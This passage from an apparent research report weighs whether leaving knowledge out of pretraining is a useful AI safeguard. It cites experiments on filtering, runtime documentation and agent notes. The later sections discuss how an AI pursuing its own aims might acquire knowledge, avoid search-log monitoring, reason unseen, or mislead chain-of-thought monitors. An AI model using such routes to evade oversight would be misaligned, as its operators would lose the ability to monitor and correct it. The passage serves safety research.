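| ServiceNow (330 tasks) | 73.6% ($0.78) | 67.3% ($1.10) | 79.1% ($1.94) | 81.2% ($1.60) |
| GitLab (192) | 76.5% ($0.28) | 79.1% ($0.48) | 80.2% ($0.50) | 78.7% ($0.71) |
| ERPNext (207) | 67.6% ($0.46) | 72.3% ($0.47) | 76.8% ($0.72) | 76.3% ($0.99) |
| All (729) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 71.8% ($0.76) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 79.2% ($1.19) |

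Documentation gave neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Opus 4.6 a clear benefit overall. On ServiceNow, it lowered Sonnet's success rate by 6.3 percentage points and raised its cost by 41%. Bechard and colleagues write that documentation added cost for both models there, but in their figures Opus's cost fell.

They trace the loss to how the ServiceNow pages are written. Most of the 61,000 pages explain how to do things by clicking, and the pages for programmers list every command without indicating which one suits a common job. Sonnet 4.6 spent many of its steps reading, then chose needlessly complicated methods. ERPNext's documentation has a page for each kind of record, with its fields and how to create it. Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.7 points there at almost no extra cost, though the gain could be due to chance, since the standard error of each score is about 3 points.

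Bechard and colleagues note that ServiceNow and GitLab are widely used and have extensive public documentation, so the models had probably learned much of it in training and had less to gain from reading it again. ERPNext is less common, which may be why the documentation helped there. The experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the documentation's quality. It also doesn't measure the full effect of learning at runtime, because agents without documentation could still try commands and learn from the replies. A model whose training had excluded business software might have needed the documentation far more.

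### Keeping what an agent has learned

When the system clears the context, the model loses anything it read there that wasn't saved. A stored cache lasts for minutes or hours. *KV-LTM* proposes keeping caches permanently as a personal assistant's memory, but at 131 KB per token, even a 500-token set of instructions takes up 65.5 MB. Notes take up far less space, but the model has to reread them and, like summaries, they leave things out.

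Bechard and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a folder where it could keep notes from one task to the next. On ServiceNow, the average cost per task fell from 78 cents to 44, and the success rate rose by 3.4 points. On ERPNext, the cost fell by 24% and the success rate rose by 5.3 points. On GitLab, the cost rose by 3 cents and the success rate rose by only 1.6 points. The agent wrote just two files there, presumably because it already knew the software.

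Most of the notes recorded traps and field names that the agent had discovered by trial and error. One records that an ERPNext setting called "so_required" does the opposite of what its name suggests. The eleven ServiceNow files averaged 3.9 KB each and totaled roughly 11,000 tokens, and the folder grew more slowly after about a third of the tasks. So a large part of the extra work on an unfamiliar system came from rediscovering the same few things. The exact savings depend on the order of the tasks, and the agent went through them only once.

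*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Dou and colleagues' *CL-bench*, tests this kind of learning where the rules are hidden and can change. It has six sequences of related problems, with 301 problems in all. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

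The researchers ran each system in two ways, either letting it keep its experience or making it start afresh on each problem, and for nearly every system they averaged the results of five runs. If the average scores are $r_{\text{kept}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ and the highest possible score is $r_{\text{max}}$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{kept}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}},$$

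which is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered. The table shows some of the results, with the cost of one run through all six sequences.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and searches them | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
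| Notes that the model writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Spending more on memory did not reliably lead to more learning. The best system cost about 10 cents per problem but captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, and the most expensive one learned about a third as much as the best. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback. On one sequence, about patient survival in medical studies, experience hardly helped.

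The ranking of the methods is less certain. The figures on Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, differ from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Claude Code ties with the full history at 24.1%, and GPT-5.4 gains 15.6% from notes, twice the paper's 7.8%. Notes also worked well for Bechard and colleagues, whose agents used software that didn't change. Taking notes requires deciding what matters, which is easier when the rules are stable and a successful command confirms each one.

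### Turning past lookups into weights

None of the systems on *Continual Learning Bench* changed its weights. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, present a way to do this with text that a system has already retrieved. They attach a separate memory network of 1.54 billion parameters to Mistral 7B, an open model whose own weights stay fixed:

1. For each piece of Wikipedia text, a keyword search finds related passages.
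2. Mistral 7B reads those passages and then predicts the text word by word. The system saves its 64 most probable choices for each token.
3. Mistral 7B predicts the same text without the passages. The memory network learns to adjust these predictions towards the saved ones.
4. When someone asks a question, the model and the memory network answer together, with no search.

The network learns only the difference that reading made to the model's predictions, so it should tend to leave correct predictions unchanged. On 38,627 questions from five datasets, the average score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 32.83% to 34.48%. Compared with an earlier design that trained its memory to imitate a search index directly, the network turned 21% fewer of the model's correct answers wrong. For a sample of Wikipedia, it also needed 32 GB of stored data during training instead of 602 GB.

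A gain of 1.65 points is small for a network more than a fifth the size of the model. Han and colleagues show that a system can turn lookups into lasting knowledge, but most of what it could have looked up is still missing from its answers. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. Users of an open-weight model have that access, but customers of a commercial service normally don't, so for them notes are the practical way to keep what a model has read.

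### How far the cost deters

The models in all of these tests had broad training, and a model that had never learned about banks might need many more searches. If Claude Opus 5.5 needed a hundred searches and pages instead of ten, the 85 cents from the first example would become about $54, because the model would process each page again at every later step. Storing the cache would reduce that to about $7. Even reading the manuals of ten thousand banks once, at the ordinary price, would cost about $7,800, though combining what they contain would be harder than reading them.

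A person or company that wants a model to work in an excluded subject would pay little for the model to read the material. The expense becomes serious mainly for a service that loads a large library for every request, and that service can reduce it with search, stored caches or training. The delay is harder to remove, but it would hardly hinder an agent that has hours to prepare and can save its notes for next time.

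## Models trained without a subject and then shown material on it

The agents in those cost tests had already learned roughly how businesses work, so the results can't show how well a model handles a subject that was absent from its training. Two groups have trained models without a subject, trained otherwise similar models with it for comparison, and then supplied some of the missing material at runtime. One group removed a narrow part of biology, and its models could use the supplied material almost as well as a model with the full training. The other removed nearly everything written after 1930, and its models remained far behind at programming even when given examples.

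### Filtering out part of biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. They avoided truly dangerous material by using a stand-in, the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio. This is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filter worked in three steps:

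1. Llama 3.3 70B listed the specialised terms in 15,231 papers on these subjects. The researchers dropped terms that were more typical of general biology, which left 6,178.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Just over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. In the strict version of the filter, the program threw out all the others. In the mild version, a small classifier reviewed the documents meant for the last stage of training and readmitted those it judged harmless.

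The filter's terms included "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces", so it must have removed plenty of text unrelated to weapons. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models saw some of their remaining text twice. The comparison is close to ideal because only the documents differed, but it was expensive, since the pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000.

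The table shows how the models did closed-book. Guessing would score 25% on every row.

| | No filter | Strict filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, choosing from four options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

In the second row, the model never saw the four options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this version. They probably scored higher in the first row because a model that can compare the options can often pick the one that stands out without knowing the subject. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer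 from the options alone, but some clues probably remained.

A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions of this kind. To check, the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the biology filter to those too. Both models' scores rose by about 2 percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

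The filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged and caused no overall loss on three tests of common sense and reading. But the unfiltered model was already weak. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the first version of the biology test. The filter therefore removed about as much as a small, lightly trained model could have learned, and a larger model might learn more from any text the filter missed.

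### The same models with an abstract to read

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when they read it. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subjects and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Every model answered each question both without the abstract and with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues compare providing the abstracts to RAG with perfect retrieval, because the model gets exactly the right passage and nothing misleading. They suggest the small remaining gap arises because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows, much as Gu and colleagues concluded about nanochat.

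How much this result means depends on how hard the questions were. The paper describes them as hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for a non-expert who has it. But Claude was instructed to write harder questions, suited to a PhD-level open-book exam and requiring deep understanding and solid background knowledge. Claude may have only partly met either standard. Either way, the answer is in a single abstract of a few hundred words, and the model only has to recognise it among four options.

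The test therefore measures reading. It doesn't require a model to find the right paper, reconcile two papers that disagree, or turn a result into a plan. In the bank example, this would be like showing the model the paragraph on replacement fees and then asking which fee applies. The test has no equivalent of the cases that Shi and colleagues' agents failed, such as putting four account requests in the right order.

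The filtered models were also still trained on a good deal of biology. Any document with fewer than two of the listed terms stayed in the training data, including school textbooks, health advice and most everyday writing about disease. A model that has learned what a cell, a gene and an infection are can make sense of an abstract about an unfamiliar virus.

O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give a model a database on the filtered subject when a trusted user is asking and withhold it from everyone else. They also note that a person who can give the model a document could have read it directly, which limits what the model adds. When they applied a further safeguard after pretraining, the filtered models became much worse at using the abstracts. People who have the weights can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning,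 though Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made this much slower in *DETER* by also suppressing the subject during pretraining.

### A model from before computers

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It also describes a "modern twin" with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation but on web pages.

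Talkie's training text predates programming languages and the electronic computer. To see whether such a model could learn to program from its context, Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Before each problem, the prompt included several other randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The researchers tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models at several sizes. They gave each model 100 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked.

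Even under this generous rule, the models trained on old text did much worse than their twins. Their scores rose slowly but steadily with model size. All of their correct programs were either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The most impressive solution involved a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The success could also be partly luck, because a model that copies the nearest function with small variations will sometimes make the right change in 100 attempts.

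Leaked modern text can't explain talkie's poor results on the programming problems, because any leaked text about computers would have improved them. Some modern text did get through the filter, and talkie can give a few details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

Talkie's gap in programming probably reflects the missing subject more than a general weakness, though the announcement doesn't separate the two exactly. A general weakness is plausible because all of talkie's training text predates digital publishing and had to be scanned, which introduces errors. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. But talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy.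 It fell behind on tests of knowledge, and about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

The twin's advantage also went beyond background knowledge, because its training data included actual Python from the web, possibly including solutions to some of these problems. Comparing a model that learned the subject in training with one that sees a few examples of it is the right way to judge exclusion, but it gives little evidence about which part of the missing training matters most. The twin's lead could come from knowing what a program is, knowing how Python works, or having seen similar solutions.

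### How able a historical model is

Talkie is also far weaker than any model in current use, which limits how much its failure shows about those models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared it with their own historical model and two modern ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible ending.

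| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. The questions use modern language and sometimes modern science, so the scores probably understate how well talkie handles subjects it was trained on. Still, models of GPT-2's generation made poor use of their context, as Chlon and Huang's test of GPT-2 showed.

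A more capable model might learn much more from the same examples. It could also reason in writing about what each line of Python does, run its code and read the error messages. The test included none of these steps, and Levine and colleagues did not give talkie a programming manual. A model given random examples has to infer the rules, and both Treutlein and colleagues' experiments and CL-bench suggest that this is harder for models than applying rules stated in a document.

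Larger historical models could show whether the slow improvement continues. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be years behind current ones, but it could follow a manual and attempt more than one-line programs.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

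Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest that a model can use a missing fact as soon as it reads it, but that a model missing a whole field of concepts still does much worse after reading a few pages of context. The filtered biology models had most of the concepts they needed to interpret an abstract, while talkie had no concept of a variable, a function or a program that runs. Removing only the rules for disputed card payments from the training data would be like the biology case, and removing everything about money, contracts and companies would be like talkie's.

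However, the two experiments differ in the task as well as in how much knowledge was missing. The biology models had the answer in their context and had to pick it out of four options, while talkie had examples of other programs and had to write a new one. The second kind of task would be harder even for a model with full knowledge of the subject. To isolate the effect of missing concepts, researchers would have to swap the tasks. For example, they could give talkie a page that explains a Python command and ask a multiple-choice question about it. If talkie did almost as well as its twin, its programming deficit would come mostly from the difficulty of writing programs. If it failed even this simpler task, the missing concepts would be the more likely cause.

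The amount of context also matters. An abstract is enough to answer a question about that abstract, but several Python functions are a tiny part of the programming material the modern twin was trained on. The experiment shows that a small amount of context doesn't replace training on a field. Nobody has measured how much talkie would improve with a hundred pages, or with an encyclopaedia it could search.

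### Suppression grows with the size of the model

Talkie's training data left out the whole modern world, so it is hard to attribute its failures to any one missing subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed one large subject, medicine, and kept modern web text for everything else. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

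Filters usually keep or discard whole documents. A news report about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, so a document filter either leaves those sentences in or loses the rest of the report. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, to find about 600 medical features in an existing model, Gemma 2 9B.
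2. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the labels covered phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
3. They used these labels to train a much smaller and cheaper classifier, which marked the whole training collection.
4. In the stronger version of the method, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In the weaker version, the model could still see medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them, much as Zhao and colleagues' models didn't learn to predict the values returned by a database.

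They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They expressed the damage from filtering as a slowdown, $C/C'$, where $C$ is the computation the filtered model used and $C'$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000 with the stronger token filter and about 30 with a document filter.

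The slowdown grew with the size of the model. A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the prediction error of unfiltered models falls as $kC^{-a}$ and that of filtered models as $k'C^{-b}$. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{k'}{k}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1-b/a}.$$

If filtered models improve more slowly on medical text, $b$ is smaller than $a$, and the slowdown increases with $C$. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered models. Larger models learn more medicine from ordinary training text, so they lose more when the medical text is filtered out.

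A 7,000-fold slowdown reflects a much smaller proportional change in error. If error fell with the 0.05 power of computation, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% more error, and a 30-fold slowdown 19% more. The exam results are easier to interpret. After training on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored at about chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

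### Words without the concepts behind them

Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. Another language model judged the answers. Answers from the models trained with token filtering were several times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and their correctness scores were at least ten times lower. The filtered models showed no major loss on everyday requests outside medicine.

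Each question put some medical words into the context, which the models could repeat but almost always misused. One wrong answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed a red eye among the causes of a red eye. The models had no material to read, so this is not a test of runtime knowledge, but it shows that a term in the context helps a model little if the model has learned nothing about it. A document full of such terms could be hard to use unless it also explained them.

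In a second test, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to see whether it could separate medical tokens from others. It did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank with scale. It did worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones at separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models' activity apparently indicated that a text was medical, or at least unfamiliar, but contained much less information about which part of medicine it belonged to.

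This combination would be awkward for an agent that has to search. A model trained without banking might recognise that a customer's request is about banking and start looking things up, but then have trouble seeing that a page on reversing a card payment is relevant and a page on overdrafts isn't. However, the test measured what information a network contains, not how well an agent searches.

Rathi and Radford didn't test whether context restores the missing skill in their models, but they note that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool. Up to 1.8 billion parameters, larger models lost more from filtering. If capable models can learn the skill from context, that trend could reverse at some size, because larger models are also better at learning from what they read, as talkie's slow improvement suggests. No experiment has yet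 measured both the loss from filtering and the recovery from context in the same models.

They argue that filtering would still help even if context restored the skill, because the model would have to work through the subject in its chain of thought. A program that watches for misuse would then have much more text to examine than if the model answered from memory.

### Removing attack material from a frontier model

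The models in these experiments are small, so it is useful to see what happens when a company filters a large one. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model based on Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI would make hacking much more common.

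Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, trained another version with that material left in, and tested both on exploiting real flaws in software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

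The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Most of that improvement evidently came from training on something other than attack material, probably programming and long tasks in general, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one.

The result is weak evidence that the model made up for the missing material by learning during the task, because other explanations fit equally well. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and K3 could already exploit a third of the flaws. If Moonshot cut material only from the new training, K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had learned about attacks. A model can also work out an attack from its general knowledge of software without reading anything about attacks. To measure runtime learning, Moonshot would have had to test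 both versions with and without documents on the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their abstracts. If the released model had gained more from the documents than the other version and closed most of the gap, that would suggest it could make up for the excluded training by reading.

The case is more useful as a warning about the limits of exclusion. O'Brien and colleagues removed obscure facts that a model can't deduce from the rest of its training, but hacking skill overlaps heavily with programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve.

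### A model without knowledge of institutions

None of these studies used a model trained without knowledge of how institutions work. Talkie comes closest, but only for institutions that developed after 1930. It would have learned a great deal about banks, companies and governments from the newspapers and court decisions in its training data. It should have learned almost nothing about online identity checks or renting computers in a data centre, both of which an AI system acting against its operators would have to deal with.

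That makes models like talkie useful for a further test. Researchers could give a historical model and its modern twin pages from the invented bank's manual, then ask questions of increasing difficulty. Both models would know what a bank is, but only the twin would know how modern card payments work. If the historical model matched its twin on stated fees and deadlines but did worse when two rules interacted, that would suggest runtime knowledge is shallower for a model without the background. The comparison would be fair only if the historical model could read well enough, and talkie may not.

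Filtering institutions out of modern text would be much harder than filtering out a part of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. They contrast this with toxic language, where filtering has not consistently made models harder to misuse. Knowledge of institutions is often precise, as with the rules for closing an account, but it is not confined to a small share of documents. Fewer than one document in ten contained two of the biology terms on their list, but a similar list that included "account", "manager" and "contract" would match a large part of the web.

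A token filter could be more selective, but it depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter significantly less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful compensated for poor labels in larger models, but worsened performance on everything else. Medical text is easier to label than some subjects because medicine has its own vocabulary. A model could learn something about how banks control money from a novel in which a clerk asks for a second signature before releasing a payment, even though the scene uses words that no list of banking terms would include.

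## Whether the friction makes exclusion a useful safeguard

Suppose a developer overcame the labelling problem and trained a capable model that knew nothing about how banks control money. Anyone who wanted it to work in a bank would give it the manual. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that supplying the knowledge this way defeats the purpose of removing it. The extent to which it does depends on who can supply the manual and how much worse the model performs with it than if it had learned the material in training.

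### Why reading can undo exclusion

Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote about unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model after training. A perfect unlearning method would produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the material, so no unlearning method can do better than exclusion, and any weakness of exclusion is also a weakness of unlearning.

The weakness they point to is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a concept or task from its prompt. Let $M$ be a model that has the knowledge, $\hat{M}$ one that lacks it, and $\hat{X}$ the inputs that call for it. They argue that for some prompt,

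$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}).$$

Shumailov and colleagues use animals as an example. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who doesn't want a model to reason about tigers can delete every mention of them, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. One sentence defining a tiger then brings the concept back. The researchers call the basic features axioms and the concepts built from them theorems. Deleting the axioms too would make that definition useless, but the model would no longer understand zebras either.

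Similarly, a model trained without examples of disputed charges would probably still have learned what customers, payments and complaints are, and could work out the concept from the manual's definition.

The paper reports no measurements, so the size of the remaining gap has to be measured in experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models nearly closed the gap when they had an abstract to read. Talkie, which lacked most of the basic principles of programming, didn't come close to closing it. The argument is therefore strongest against narrow exclusions.

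Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as the model is in use. They doubt that such filters can be complete, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

### Could the person have searched without the model?

O'Brien and colleagues reply in a 2025 footnote that a person who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly. This is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what a page says.

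O'Brien (2026), the paper's first author, withdrew the reply in an online post in autumn 2026, calling it a product of the chatbot era. O'Brien can program, yet gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. The agents mostly supply labour, which a search engine doesn't. One researcher's experience doesn't show how much a malicious novice would gain. Measuring that would require comparing people who have only a search tool with people who also have a filtered model. But the footnote did leave out the fact that an agent able to find and apply eighteen documents saves its user from having to understand them.

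The footnote also doesn't apply to an AI system acting on its own behalf, because there is no person whose unaided searching could be used for comparison.

### Controlling the documents and watching the lookups

A company can also reserve sensitive databases for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

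A gate of this kind is worth having if the knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. It would do little to restrict knowledge of banks, which anyone can get from banks' websites, law textbooks and their own correspondence. Most companies that use an office agent would also want the gate to give that agent trusted access.

Another reply is that acquiring knowledge at runtime leaves traces. Rathi and Radford made this point about the chain of thought, and it applies even more clearly to search queries and page requests, which a hosting company can log. Recalling knowledge from the weights produces no such log. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that monitoring user interactions can help developers cut off malicious users, though some misuse is hard to detect. It describes chain-of-thought monitoring as effective but sometimes unreliable, and warns that models trained to write harmless-looking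 reasoning can learn to mislead.

The search log may also fail to show whether an agent is misusing institutional knowledge. An agent that looks up a bank's identity checks makes the same search whether it is opening an account for a customer or for itself. If it read the page last month for a legitimate job and kept notes, it doesn't need to search again.

### Reasoning that does not appear in writing

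A model can do some reasoning without writing it down, but in that reasoning it can use only facts it has learned in training or read in its context. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* when they suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage. They are concerned about out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on something from its training that the prompt doesn't mention.

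This reply is sound until the model reads the material. After that, the model can use the material in unwritten reasoning too, as Greenblatt's tests with tables of facts showed. Exclusion therefore can't permanently keep a subject out of a model's unwritten reasoning. It does mean that the model must first realise there is something to look for and then read it, and the reading can be observed.

### How friction fades as reliability improves

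A typical task at the invented bank depends on 18.6 documents. Suppose an agent finds and correctly applies each one with probability $p$, independently of the rest, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of success is

$$s = p^{18.6},$$

and its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-s)^k$.

| Reliability per document | One try | All of four tries | At least one of ten tries |
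|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 0.04% | 78% |
| 95% | 39% | 2% | 99% |
| 99% | 83% | 47% | Nearly 100% |

Raising an agent's success rate per document from 90% to 99% takes it from failing most tasks to completing most of them. The formula can also be applied roughly to the benchmark's past scores. The best search agent at launch completed 25.5% of the tasks, which corresponds to 92.9% per document. The leading model in late 2026 scored 51.3%, which corresponds to 96.5%. If the test conditions were similar, halving the error rate per document was enough to double the score.

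The two right-hand columns suit different purposes. A bank needs an agent that serves every customer correctly, so Shi and colleagues also reported how often an agent succeeded in all four attempts. Someone attempting fraud might need to succeed only once. There can therefore be a real hazard despite a low benchmark score, even at 90% per document.

But the last column is too pessimistic about safety, because real failures repeat. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the bank's tasks on average and 20.6% of them on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model evidently did some tasks almost every time and others almost never. If a share $u$ of tasks contains an obstacle that defeats every attempt, and $s$ is the chance of success on the others, the chance of at least one success becomes

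$$(1-u)\left(1-(1-s)^k\right),$$

which never exceeds $1-u$ however large $k$ is.

Missing background is likely to cause this kind of obstacle. An agent that doesn't know that companies assign purchases to a budget won't look for the rule on its first try or its tenth. This is probably the best reason to expect exclusion to hold up against repeated attempts. But a hint from a person, or a second model with different gaps in its knowledge, can remove the obstacle.

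Repeated tries also help only if the user can fail and try again, and if someone can recognise the try that worked. A bank, for example, may block an applicant after one failed identity check. A user who receives ten plans and can't tell which is sound has gained much less than the table indicates.

### Three situations

What exclusion achieves depends on who wants the knowledge and who controls the model. The table compares three situations, and the last column lists the friction that matters most in each.

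| | Without live search | With live search | Main friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses an open-weight model | The person loads saved documents or fine-tunes the model | The agent finds documents itself, unseen by the developer | Shallow understanding |
| A person misuses a hosted model | The person has to paste in the material, which the company can screen | The company can log or block the lookups | Slowness and cost |
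| A system pursues an aim its developers did not intend | The system has only what its work puts in front of it | The system can read whatever it thinks to look for | Difficulty combining knowledge, then context length |

Removing live search from an open-weight model hardly helps, because the person running it can download the documents first. Slowness and expense also hardly matter when nobody is watching and having the model read the documents costs little. The remaining barrier is that the model may not understand the subject well enough from documents to be useful, but the person can improve that by fine-tuning.

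Filtering resists fine-tuning better than other safeguards do. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, and the models still performed worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such fine-tuning attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be harder to obtain, since the research dataset they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to create, though text about banks costs almost nothing. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this risk comes mainly from well-resourced people and groups.

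A company that hosts a model keeps the weights, so it can screen prompts, answers and search results. Each lookup costs the user little money, but a task that takes thirty lookups gives the company thirty chances to notice it. A sceptic can object that a screen good enough to stop looked-up knowledge would also stop recalled knowledge, making exclusion redundant. O'Brien and colleagues reply that screens let some attacks through. Exclusion then limits what an attacker gets from a model that has stopped refusing, or from stolen weights. This reply is weaker when the model has live search, because an attacker who gets past the prompt screen can tell the model to search for the excluded knowledge.

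When a system pursues its own aim, nobody picks out documents for it or tells it which rules matter. It has to notice, for example, that a rule about pending disputes affects a plan about something else, and it has to keep the plan coherent over a long project. Friction in combining knowledge therefore matters more here than the price of a search, which its operators would be paying anyway. Exclusion is most effective if the system also has no live search. Even then, an agent whose job is to close credit cards will read the closure protocol and learn part of what was left out of its training.

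O'Brien is also interested in the case of an uncooperative AI. Many of the measures researchers have proposed for controlling one rely on computer security, so a model that knew little about hacking would be easier to contain. Unlike a fraudster with downloaded weights, an uncooperative AI can't count on unlimited tries, because one visible failure could lead its operators to shut it down.

### What exclusion costs

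Excluding harmful knowledge from training can also remove useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models with and without that text. Removing it lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. Stricter filtering mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

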